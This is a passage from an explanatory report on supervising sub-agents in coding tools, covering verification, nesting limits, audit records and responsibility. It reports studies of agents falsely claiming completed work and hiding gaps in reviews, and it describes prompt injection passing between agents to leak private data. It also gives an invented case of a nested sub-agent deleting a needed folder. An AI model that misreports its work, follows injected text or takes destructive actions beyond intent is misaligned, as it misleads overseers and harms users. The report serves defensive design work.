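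Anthropic also designed the test, chose the dangerous commands and sells the product that scored best. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside testers Anthropic brought in, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with hidden instructions, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But recent Claude models in bypass mode, which has no classifier, were hijacked in only 0.09% of attempts on average. Nearly all the resistance in that test came from the models themselves, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

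A classifier lacks some information about what the person intended, and better testing can't supply it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the environment. In the billing example, the person would immediately recognise an unwanted change to the invoice layout if they saw it, but auto mode allows the sub-agent to make that change without consulting the classifier because the file is in the working directory.

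Anthropic recommends that people check changes to production infrastructure themselves, and doesn't present auto mode as a substitute for careful review of high-stakes systems. They can do this without approving every action, because an "ask" rule makes Claude Code request approval for a chosen command even in auto mode. In the release example, the person could let the classifier handle the tests and the security review, and add an ask rule for the command that publishes the release. The request would then come once, near the end, when waiting for the person holds up little work and a wrong answer would do the most harm.

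## False and manipulated reports

The checks on a sub-agent's actions don't show that its report is true. A parent that acts on a false report can publish a broken release without violating any permission rule.

In the release example, suppose the security review should cover 85 files. Its report could mislead the parent in any of these ways:

| Problem | Example | What the transcript contains | What the parent sees |
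| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Mistaken report | The sub-agent misreads the upload code and calls it safe | The code, followed by the wrong conclusion | The conclusion |
| Claim of work not done | The sub-agent opens 60 files and reports a review of all 85 | No tool calls for 25 of the files | "Reviewed all 85 files" |
| Injected instructions | A file contains text addressed to AI agents, and the report repeats it | The text, as the output of a file read | Advice in the sub-agent's own words |

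A careful reader of the transcript could catch all of these problems. The report, however, leaves out the code that would expose the mistake. Only the absence of tool calls in the transcript contradicts the claim about 85 files, and the parent can't notice that absence because a report lists no tool calls. The report also doesn't identify the source of the injected text, so the parent can't tell that it came from a stranger's file.

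Confident wording is also a poor guide to whether a report is reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### Real work, wrong conclusion

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of those sessions, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). These agents were reporting to people, but a parent agent receives the same kind of message from a sub-agent.

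The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside genuine work:

- An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done". It had pushed them to the wrong repository.
- An agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined an older version.
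- A plugin passed a start-up test with a simulated client, and the agent reported that it should start normally. It hung as soon as the user tried it.

Each of these agents would have produced a real test result if asked for evidence. Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). These figures cover only problems that a user noticed.

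### How often a claim of success is false

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claim to have completed a task when the state of the system shows otherwise. Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. After each run, a program compares the final database with the expected one, so the verdict doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failed runs' closing messages by their wording and checked 200 of the labels by hand, agreeing with 91.5% of them.

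| Tasks | Failed runs | False claims as a share of failures | False claims as a share of all success claims |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Airline | 393 | 45% | About 11% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | About 12% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | About 0.4% |

The last column matters most to a parent agent, which has no advance information about which runs failed. It is calculated from Advani's counts, assuming that agents claimed success in every successful run. On that assumption, about one in nine airline or retail success claims was false.

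In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this kept false claims rare, but treats it as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks worked this way. The rate of false claims also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

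In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents recorded their own runs as "success" or "fail" in a database. They recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. This figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and excludes runs that ended without a status and two agent designs that always recorded success.

### What changes when the agent delegates

The newer *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested sub-agents directly. Six Claude and GPT-5.6 models reviewed collections of 100 to 519 files. In half of the 1,200 runs, the agent had to use sub-agents, and in the other half it wasn't allowed to. The researchers counted a file as opened if the parent or a sub-agent had seen at least one line unique to it. They also planted defects for the agents to find.

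| Result | Without sub-agents | With sub-agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Runs that opened every file | 43% | 67.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews that didn't disclose the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Incomplete reviews without disclosure, as a share of all runs | 46% | 30.5% |

Using sub-agents made misleading reviews rarer overall because more reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, the final answer was less likely to mention it. Final answers disclosed the gap in 12 of the 195 incomplete reviews with sub-agents, compared with 66 of 342 without them.

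Smyth and colleagues scored the parent's final answer, so their results don't show whether the sub-agents concealed the gaps or the parent dropped their warnings when it combined the reports. The results also don't show how often sub-agents' own reports are false. The researchers quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They designed their tasks to demand thorough reading, so the rates probably don't apply to easier work.

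Skipping files led to missed defects. In a related test that did not require delegation, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files in a security audit, told the user it had read the full source, and missed all four planted defects. Across that test, agents also failed to report 17% of the defects even though they had seen every relevant line. When the researchers gave a model a mathematical proof with a faulty step, some runs restated the step correctly and then certified the proof.

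Newer models may do better. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, but it suggests that a parent agent should focus its checking on reports of success.

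### How an injected instruction reaches the parent

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same conversation. If a web page contains an instruction, the model may follow it, even though neither the user nor the parent agent wrote it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

A sub-agent with read-only tools can't edit or publish anything itself, but if untrusted material hijacks it, its report can still mislead a parent that may be able to do both. Suppose the security review covers an outside library, and a file in that library contains a note to AI agents saying that every release needs an extra configuration change. Without exceeding its permissions, the sub-agent lists the change under "required before release", and the parent makes it.

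*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of spread with a parent and two sub-agents. One sub-agent could query a staff database, and the other could send emails. The researchers placed hostile text in a public part of the database. A user with access to private records then asked an ordinary question. An attack succeeded only if the private data reached the attacker's address, so the instruction had to pass from the first sub-agent to the parent and then to the second sub-agent.

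| Models | Average number of questions per leak |
| :- | :- |
| GPT-4.1 mini throughout | 4 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout | 9 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 throughout | 17 to 56 |
| o4-mini throughout | One leak in 3,000 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 throughout | No leaks in 3,000 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 parent, GPT-4.1 mini sub-agents | 6 to 16 |
| GPT-4.1 mini parent, Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents | 84 and 250 in two set-ups, no leaks in four |

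The ranges cover databases of different sizes and attackers with and without knowledge of the database's structure.

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack when it filled all the roles, but as a parent it didn't protect a team with weaker sub-agents. Naik and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the hostile instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the parent never received the suspicious original. Using cheaper sub-agents to save money is common, but a sub-agent that reads untrusted pages may need a model that resists injection well, even if the reading itself is easy.

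These models are all from 2025, and newer ones are often harder to hijack. Even so, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that in a six-agent test system, attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks that spread by manipulating the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time.

### What Claude Code does to a report

Claude Code scans a sub-agent's final report before the parent's model reads it. According to Anthropic, the harness can change or label the report in these ways:

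1. **Escaping.** If the text imitates Claude Code's own output, such as a system reminder or a label that introduces the user's words, the scan inserts a backslash. The parent's model should then read the imitation as ordinary text.
2. **A warning line.** The scan adds a line at the top if the report imitates a system tag or mentions certain permission settings, such as the one that bypasses all requests. It leaves the mention of the setting unchanged.
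3. **A header.** The harness labels the text as sub-agent output. The header states that any instructions or claims of approval in the report are the sub-agent's words and carry no authority from the user.

The scan matches patterns without assessing whether the content is malicious. It would add a warning line to an honest report that mentions the bypass setting, but probably not to a politely worded request to change the release configuration. It never removes anything or checks whether the sub-agent did the work it describes.

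The header is also only text, so the model can still follow an instruction below it. If it does, the tool call goes through the usual permission checks and any sandbox. In auto mode, the check on return may add its own warning. A separate Anthropic scanner looks for injection in tool output, including the web pages and files a sub-agent reads, and adds a warning before the agent sees that output, so the harness can flag the original wording before a sub-agent paraphrases it.

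Anthropic says that scanning reports is no substitute for restricting what a sub-agent can access. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) tested such restrictions on a parent and sub-agents that repaired code. Before any agent read the repository, the harness used trusted input to set the maximum permissions the task could require. It then gave each agent its own permissions and checked every tool call against the calling agent's permissions. The injected action ran in 3 of 75 trials, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the other arrangements. But if a parent's task requires permission to publish, a false report can still lead it to publish too early.

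### Why the apparent sender matters

Developers train models to give a user's instructions more weight than tool output, so where a harness puts a sub-agent's report can affect how the model treats it. Claude Code marks the notification containing a background sub-agent's report as an automated event, not a message from the user.

LangChain's notification reaches the parent's model as a user message. Separate metadata helps the user distinguish it from a real user message, but the model may have only the wording to distinguish them. If the sub-agent's report contains "The release is approved, go ahead and publish", the model could mistake it for the user's decision.

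LangChain doesn't describe a header like Claude Code's, but developers can have each sub-agent label its report. They can also turn off parent notifications and let the parent fetch the report with the check tool, which returns it as tool output. Without notifications, the parent has to know when to check.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5, so Mythos 5.1 may be easier to mislead with a forged approval.

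Malicious instructions can also pass from parent to sub-agent. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes a parent that reads a hostile instruction in a repository and passes it on in a task message. The task message takes the place of a user's message, so text from a file gains a user's authority. *When Child Inherits* (2026) points out that a fork automatically receives any injected text in the parent's conversation.

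A parent may also misplace its trust in a sub-agent that has a false label. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which the parent's list wrongly showed a sub-agent as belonging to the parent's own model family. The parent had that sub-agent install a package and asked no other agent to check the work. A single run can't show that the label caused the parent to do this.

### Ways to check a report

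| Check | Cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Rerun the test | 12 minutes in the release example, but few tokens | False or outdated claims that the tests pass | Anything the tests don't cover, and tests that always pass |
| Inspect the changed files | Tokens in proportion to the changes | Missing or unwanted edits | Faults visible only when the program runs, and actions outside the files |
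| Require quoted evidence | Perhaps 50 tokens per finding, plus a lookup | Invented findings and wrong locations | Files the sub-agent never opened, and real quotes that don't support the claim |
| Ask a second agent | Up to the cost of the original job, or more | Errors of reasoning and gaps in the work | Errors both agents make, and false information in the record |

**Rerunning the test** is often worthwhile because the parent needs to run it after merging anyway. The parent should run the command itself and check its exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. This wouldn't have caught the test in Async-RBench that printed "FAIL" without signalling an error, or the agent with 225 passing tests that had pushed to the wrong repository.

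**Inspecting the changed files** would show whether the billing sub-agent had altered the invoice layout, but it can't verify a security review, which changes no files. For a review, the harness could compare the files the report lists as reviewed with the sub-agent's tool calls, as Smyth and colleagues did. A program can make this comparison without a model, but it shows only which files the sub-agent opened, not whether it understood them.

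**Quoted evidence** is easy to verify because a program can search for the exact words in the named file. The parent also sees the original wording, which a paraphrase may disguise. But if the file contains injected instructions, a quote can copy them directly into the parent's context, so the parent should request short quotes and treat them as data.

A second agent that checks a sub-agent's report can use many tokens if it reads the whole transcript. Reading only the report uses far fewer, but leaves the agent with little evidence for judging whether the report is true.

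Even a full transcript doesn't guarantee a good review. Advani asked five models to judge whether successes were real or false, using several prompts. The best result was 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the judges the full task requirements didn't help, because they tended to believe confident language. A simple program that counted words and phrases did much better. When each method could flag 10% of the runs, the program found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. However, half of the program's flags were wrong, and it worked less well on types of task it hadn't been trained on.

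A stronger model with a better procedure can catch more unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra break each report into claims and compare them with the session's record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When the same model had the same records but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. A parent that has another model check a report should therefore ask for a verdict and evidence on each claim, not just whether the report looks right.

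That method still relies on an accurate record. *Hearsay* (2026) made a failed test appear as passed both to the agent and in its record. In 12 of 14 such runs, an examiner who had only the record concluded that the change had fixed the fault, the same number as in the 14 honest runs. Exit codes collected outside the agent exposed all 11 of the false results they were used to check, with no false alarms in the honest runs.

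None of these checks is designed to detect injected instructions. An accurate quote can still contain them, and a second agent that reads the same page may follow them too. If a report calls for an action that the task didn't require, such as a change to the release configuration, the parent should ask the user before taking it.

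## Nested sub-agents, record keeping and responsibility

A sub-agent can start its own sub-agents, which puts more reports between the work and the person who asked for it. In the release example, the security reviewer could give each part of the program to a nested sub-agent, and each of those could start another to confirm a suspected fault. Anthropic suggests nesting for delegated tasks that split into parallel parts, such as a reviewer that starts a verifier for each finding.

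### How fast a tree grows

Suppose the main agent starts four sub-agents, each of those starts four more, and each of those starts another four:

4 + 16 + 64 = 84 sub-agents

A fourth layer would add 256 sub-agents. About three-quarters of the 84 in the first three layers are in the third, furthest from the person. If each of the 84 starts with 13,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, as in the earlier cost example, together they take in about 1.1 million tokens before they do any work.

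Nested sub-agents can multiply without anyone intending it. If a person writes "use sub-agents to check everything thoroughly" and the main agent copies that sentence into its task messages, every layer may follow it again. OpenAI warned about this "repeated fan-out" in its June 2026 documentation for Codex, which allowed only one layer by default. The September version no longer lists a depth setting, but Codex may still have a limit.

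| Product | Layers below the main agent | Sub-agents running at once | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, late 2026 | 3 by default | 20 by default | No limit |
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 by default | 6 open threads by default | No setting listed |
| Codex, September 2026 | No setting listed | Codex chooses, unless the user sets a number | No setting listed |
| OpenAI's Agents API | No setting listed | 6 by default | No setting listed |
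| OpenAI's Responses API (beta feature) | No fixed limit | 3 by default | No fixed limit |

Developers send requests to OpenAI's models through the Responses API. OpenAI counts every descendant, but not the main agent, towards its limit of three.

**A depth limit** caps the number of sub-agent layers and keeps the chain of reports short. At the limit, Claude Code withholds the Agent tool, so the sub-agent has to do the work itself. A fork at the limit keeps the tool but gets an error if it uses it. The limit doesn't restrict how many sub-agents one agent can start, so a main agent with one layer below it can still start 84 directly.

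**A concurrency limit** protects the machine and slows spending. With Claude Code's defaults, the tree above probably couldn't open fully, because the first two layers use all 20 slots if waiting sub-agents count as running. Attempts to start the third layer would fail, and the 16 sub-agents in the second layer would have to do the work themselves. This is better than queueing the launches, because the 16 would then be waiting for nested sub-agents that couldn't start until one of the 16 finished, and the whole tree would hang.

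But a concurrency limit doesn't cap the total number of sub-agents. An agent can start one after another all night without reaching it. In Claude Code, sessions with the "ultracode" setting are exempt from the limit, and members of agent teams have their own limits.

**A token budget** does limit the total. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, describes one for Codex that covers all the threads together. His sample configuration allows a million tokens, with a weight of 1 for text the model writes and 0.1 for text it reads. A step that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 500 would then use 5,500 of the budget, assuming cached text counts too:

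1,000,000 / 5,500 ≈ 182 steps

That is about 30 steps each for six sub-agents, or about two each for 84. The budget is a soft limit, so Vaughan advises leaving room for one full response from every agent that may be running. His blog is this report's only source for how the feature works.

Some restrictions also apply only at the top layer. When a Claude Code session runs as a custom agent, that agent's definition can list which types of sub-agent it may start, but such a list has no effect in a sub-agent's definition. To prevent a reviewer sub-agent from delegating, a user can remove its Agent tool or set the depth limit to 1, which turns off nesting for the whole session.

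### A result and an error on the way up

Say the main agent has a security reviewer, which has a sub-agent for the upload code, which has a verifier. The verifier tests one suspected fault, and its finding passes through three reports:

1. **Verifier to upload reviewer:** "A double file extension gets past the upload check. Confirmed on Linux. I couldn't start the Windows version, so it is untested."
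2. **Upload reviewer to security reviewer:** "Double extensions get past the upload check (tested on Linux)."
3. **Security reviewer to main agent:** "One fault: on Linux, double extensions get past the upload check."

The main agent now has reason to think that Windows is safe, so it may fix the Linux version and publish both. No report contains an obvious lie, and an agent that compared each report only with the one before it might approve all three.

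Errors get lost more easily when sub-agents are nested. Suppose an API error stops the verifier. The harness informs the upload reviewer, which can resume the verifier, test the fault itself or carry on without the test. If the upload reviewer then finishes normally, the harness delivers its report as an ordinary success. The security reviewer learns of the failure only if the upload reviewer mentions it. A program could have detected the original error status, but that status isn't passed up to the second layer, so every layer from there upwards depends on a model reporting the error in its text.

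If each report keeps a given caveat with probability 0.9, the chance that it reaches the main agent is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

If each of the 64 bottom-layer sub-agents in the tree of 84 reported one caveat, the main agent would receive about 47 and miss about 17.

The 0.9 is invented, and multiplying assumes that a caveat's chance of surviving each report doesn't depend on whether it survived the earlier ones. Real reports probably depart from this in both directions. Some caveats are hard to overlook, while others disappear the first time a report is shortened. If nine in ten always survived and the tenth never did, 90% would reach the top. But agents higher up have to fit more findings into each report, so the chance could fall at each level. If it fell from 0.9 to 0.8 and then 0.7, only about half the caveats would reach the top. The undisclosed gaps in Smyth and colleagues'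 study suggest that 0.9 may be too high, if it was the parents that dropped them.

A simple remedy is for each parent to copy its sub-agents' lists of failed and untested work into its own report word for word. A program can check that no entry is missing. The lists get longer towards the top, but 64 short lines are a much smaller problem than a wrong release.

### When the agent that asked has already ended

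When a nested sub-agent outlasts its parent, as it can in some Claude Code scripts, its report goes to the main conversation without the context needed to interpret it. For example, the upload reviewer might finish before its verifier does. The main agent, which already has a security report calling the fault "suspected", then receives a message that "the second case also fails". The harness delivered the result correctly, but the main agent may not know what the second case was, because the reviewer wrote the verifier's task message and has since finished. Reports from detached sub-agents, including the verifier, should therefore make sense to someone who hasn't read their tasks.

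Resuming a sub-agent can also change where its result goes. In an interactive Claude Code session, if one sub-agent resumes another that has finished, the resumed one reports to the one that resumed it. But if a sub-agent messages an agent it reports to, such as its own parent, the harness resumes that agent without redirecting its results, since otherwise the two could end up reporting to each other.

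In the Responses API, a response sent over an ordinary HTTP connection stays open until every active agent has finished or paused for a tool that the developer's application must run. A nested sub-agent therefore can't keep running after the response ends, but one slow agent can delay the response's completion.

### What a person needs to reconstruct events

In an invented example, customers complain two days after the release that their exported reports are missing. A sub-agent in the third layer deleted the folder `exports/` while freeing up disk space. To find out why, a person needs five kinds of record.

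| Record | Question it answers | How it can fall short |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Parent and child identifiers | Which agent started this one? | One ID can cover several runs |
| Task messages | What did the parent ask for? | Codex encrypts some of them |
| Transcripts | What did the agent read and run? | The harness deletes them after a while |
| Permission decisions | Who allowed the deletion? | One answer may cover a whole session |
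| File changes | What did the agent change? | Agents that share a disk leave one mixed set of changes |

While agents are running, Claude Code shows them as a tree below the prompt. Each row has a count of its descendants in the panel, and opening a row shows the sub-agent's siblings, its direct children and the path back to the main conversation. The tree is useful for supervision but not as a record, because a successful sub-agent's row disappears as soon as it finishes. The user can still open its transcript from the task list for another 30 seconds.

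After that, the person has the transcript files. Each sub-agent's file name contains its ID but doesn't show which agent started it. The harness gives the ID to the parent, so the person can find the parent by searching the other transcripts for that ID. Explore and Plan sub-agents return no ID, so for those the person has to match the wording of the task instead. A transcript also marks each point where a summary replaced older messages, which can explain why an agent ignored an earlier instruction.

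In LangChain's records, a program can follow the stored thread IDs from the deletion up to the main agent without searching any text. OpenAI's Responses API puts the same information in the agent's name, so the path `/root/reviewer/tester` identifies a tester that the reviewer started. According to OpenAI, the Agents API records which agent requested each launch, and a developer can look up which agent ran a particular command. The service saves each sub-agent's history separately, though the live event stream isn't a full transcript.

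An entry may be ambiguous even when the set of links leading to it is complete. When Claude Code resumes a sub-agent, it starts a new run under the old ID, so a sub-agent that failed on Monday can appear as running on Tuesday. An investigator therefore needs the times of the runs as well as the ID.

Deletion of the transcripts is the simpler problem. Claude Code keeps them for 30 days by default, so they would still be there two days after the release. If the missing folder held annual reports that nobody opened until January, the person would have only the final state of the disk and perhaps the main agent's summary. Users can lengthen the period. They can also write their own log with hooks, small programs that Claude Code runs at set points, including when a sub-agent starts or ends and before and after each of its tool calls. A log stored on another machine would also survive if an agent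 deleted files on this one.

Some actions may leave no trace in the conversation that continues. Anthropic describes this happening when a person moves a session to the background while a shell command is still running in the foreground. The harness may stop the command after about ten seconds, and because the background session has no record that the command started, Claude may run it again. If the command was halfway through deleting or sending something, the agent would need that record to know that part of the work may already be done.

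### The missing task messages in Codex

In the `exports/` case, the most important record is the task message that led to the deletion. It would show whether a parent told the sub-agent to delete the folder or the sub-agent decided to do so on its own. In some Codex sessions, the user may not be able to read that message.

The cause is the encryption that OpenAI introduced in June. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* that the encryption covers the first task message, later messages and follow-up tasks. The local history still shows that a parent delegated something, and the sub-agent's output remains readable. A second change on 14 July also removed the task text from the list of agents.

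As of mid-July, the encryption applied to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not to the smaller Luna. Vaughan lists GPT-5.5 as encrypted, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that OpenAI had apparently switched it back to readable messages.

OpenAI hadn't given a reason by then. Some developers suspected that it wanted to stop rivals from training their models on the messages. The Decoder considers privacy just as plausible, because OpenAI's API already encrypts intermediate data so that its servers don't have to store readable text. Neither reason requires hiding the task from the person whose computer runs the agent. In the bug report *Regression*, GitHub user ignatremizov asks OpenAI to keep a readable copy beside the encrypted one, and Vaughan says a community version of Codex already does this. But anyone who wanted to train a model on the messages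 could use the readable copy, so the proposal doesn't help if OpenAI's aim is to stop rivals from doing that.

In the meantime, a hook might log the task message before encryption, but Vaughan warns that it may run too late and capture only the encrypted text. A more reliable method is to start separate Codex sessions from a script and keep each task in a file, though the user must then do the parent agent's coordinating. OpenAI's customers need such records to audit what their agents did. *Running Codex safely* explains that OpenAI preserves logs of its own Codex agents for the same purpose.

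### Who authorised the deletion?

Suppose the investigator does recover every message in the `exports/` case:

- **Person to main agent:** "Get the release out, and clean up anything we don't need."
- **Main agent to first layer:** "Free up disk space before the release."
- **First layer to second:** "Find large folders that the program doesn't use, and remove them."
- **Second layer to third:** "Delete the folders on this list."

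The program writes to `exports/` but never reads from it, so the second-layer sub-agent put it on the list. An hour earlier, the person had allowed deletion commands for the rest of the session, so the harness didn't show another approval prompt.

The permission is easy to trace to that answer, but it is much harder to find who decided to remove the folder. The person approved a clean-up, the second layer picked the folder, and the third carried out a precise order. A full record can only show that no one who knew what the folder was for decided that it could be removed.

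Outside services may record even less. In the Agents API, sub-agents inherit the credentials for the parent's connected tools. If 20 agents use one credential, the service's own log may show only that the account deleted something. Cancelling the credential to stop one agent also cuts off the other 19, including those doing useful work.

**Signed grants** could make authority easier to trace and withdraw. The person's system would give the main agent a grant such as "may delete files in `build/` until 6 p.m.". The main agent could pass on a narrower grant, such as one for `build/tmp/` only, and each sub-agent could narrow it again. Before a deletion, the harness or service would check every signature back to the person. Cancelling a grant would also cancel those derived from it, but no others. The deletion of `exports/` would have failed because no grant covered that folder.

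This works only if someone sets the right limits in advance. A grant that is too narrow blocks legitimate work, while a grant for the whole disk would have allowed this deletion with every signature valid. A grant can specify a folder and an action, but not what "don't need" meant. Cancelling a grant doesn't restore a deleted folder, and a service that only verifies signatures will accept the cancelled grant until it expires. To refuse it immediately, the service has to check a current list at every request, which adds delay and another system that can fail.

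**Making each parent answer for its sub-agents' work** would give every action a named agent that vouched for it. The second layer would have to check the deletions before reporting them, and attach its evidence. The first layer would then check the second, and so on. But a tree of 84 sub-agents would need 84 checks, often by the same model with the same blind spots. An agent also can't pay for the damage or lose its job, so a person or a company has to be responsible, and they will reasonably ask what they could have known about a folder three layers down.

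A stricter version would require a person to approve a task before it passes below a certain layer or exceeds a certain level of risk. This restores a human decision, but the person gets more requests and may approve them without reading. Such a rule is probably worth having for little besides deletion, payment and publication.

In the `exports/` case, the person who allowed all deletions had the best chance to prevent the loss, though few people granting that permission would picture a sub-agent three layers down using it. The harness's developer decided that the permission would extend that far. It seems fair to hold both partly responsible, even though the loss happened because the agent misunderstood.

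### Is a person who sees only the summary in control?

Companies often describe agents as working under human control. Claude Code's agent view, a screen that lists a person's background sessions, is a good place to test that claim, because it is made for people who aren't watching every step. Each session has one row, and its sub-agents have none. A small model writes the one-line summary in the row. If that summary and the main agent's own message each keep a caveat with probability 0.9, a caveat from the third layer now has to survive five steps:

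0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The person still has some control. A session that needs an answer moves to the top of the list. The person has to open the session to answer a permission request, so a quick reply from the list can't approve one by accident. They can also open the session to inspect its tree of sub-agents, and they can stop the whole session at any time.

None of this would have saved `exports/`. The earlier answer covered the deletion, so no request appeared. The row might have read "Release ready, disk space freed", which was true. The person could have opened the session and found the third-layer sub-agent, but had no reason to look. The folder was already gone by the time the summary appeared.

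Codex users can have a single sub-agent stopped. In ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI, the web sidebar shows sub-agents' activity but has no controls for stopping or adjusting an individual one. A user who sees a sub-agent making a mistake may therefore have to deal with it through the main agent.

So a person who reads only the summary controls whether the session starts and continues, and any action the harness holds for approval. They have no useful control over the other actions, however good the summary is, because it arrives after those actions are done. To prevent this loss, the person would have needed an ask rule for deletions outside `build/`, which would have shown them the folder's name before the deletion.
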